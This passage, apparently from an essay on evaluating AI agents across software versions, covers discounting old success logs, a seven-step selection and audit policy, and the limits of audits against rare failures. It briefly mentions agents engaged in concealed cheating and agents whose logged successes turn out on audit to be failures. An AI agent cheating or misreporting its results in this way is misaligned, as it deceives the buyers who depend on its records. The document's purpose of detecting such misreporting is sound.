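tasks on the new version. For an agent that is 90% reliable, a log of 2,000 tasks is worth about 620 new ones if updates typically change reliability by one point, about 200 if they change it by two points, and only 35 if they change it by five. When the typical change is two points, even an infinitely long log is worth no more than 225 tasks.

Suppose the old version succeeded on 90% of 2,000 tasks and the new one succeeds on 96 of its first 100. If an update typically changes the success rate by two points, the company should count the old rate as if it came from 200 tasks and the new one as 100, which gives an estimate of 92%. If updates usually improve the agent, it should first add the average improvement to the old rate. The company has to learn the typical change from earlier updates, and an unusually large update could make the estimate badly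 wrong.

This discount shouldn't apply to serious misconduct, because a vendor could then still clear an agent's record by changing its version number. The company could discount old success rates but keep incidents such as concealed cheating on the vendor's record until separate tests show that the new version doesn't repeat them. Some vendors will then have to pay for tests for faults they have already fixed.

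Frequent releases make version records hard to use. Cursor can release several versions of Composer in a day, so each version's log may cover only a few hours. A buyer would have to group versions, for example by week, and accept that many small changes within a group can add up.

### A policy for the company

With 20 candidates and thousands of tasks to assign, the company could do the following:

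1. Decide how much success, cost and safety count before seeing any results, then run every agent on the same 200 tasks from its own work.
2. Take the agent with the highest combined score and run it on 200 new tasks. Reject it only if it succeeds on fewer than 85%, and use the new success rate for planning.
3. Give the winner about 90% of the work and divide the rest at random among the next four agents. In the shrinkage example, this costs about 0.1 points of reliability, and it keeps the other records up to date and gives unlucky agents another chance.
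4. Each month, audit 150 of the winner's recorded successes, chosen at random after the work is finished.
5. Record reports of broken tasks separately, and start by checking about one in five.
6. Replace a fifth of the tasks in any reusable hidden test every quarter, and keep one monitor out of both training and selection.
7. After an update, count the old log as at most 200 tasks, and run the new version on 100 new tasks before giving it the full workload.

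The audits require the most continuing effort. If each takes a little over an hour, as the expert comparisons in GDPval did, 150 audits will occupy one person for about a month. Dividing the work evenly among the top five agents would give more protection against a hidden fault in any one of them, but each would get only 30 audits, too few to establish that any of them is good.

Suppose the winner's log shows a 4% failure rate, and the auditors find that eight of 150 recorded successes were failures. The company should then estimate a true failure rate of about 9%, with a 95% range from roughly 6% to 14%, and plan for about 90 failures in the next thousand tasks instead of 40. Four months of audits would halve the width of that range, but the vendor will probably have released another version by then.

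The policy can't rule out rare disasters. If one task in a thousand ends in a serious failure, a month of audits has only a 14% chance of including one, and the company would need about 3,000 clean audits to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Larger samples also can't reveal failures that the auditors don't recognise, or show how the agent would behave on a kind of task the company has never given it.
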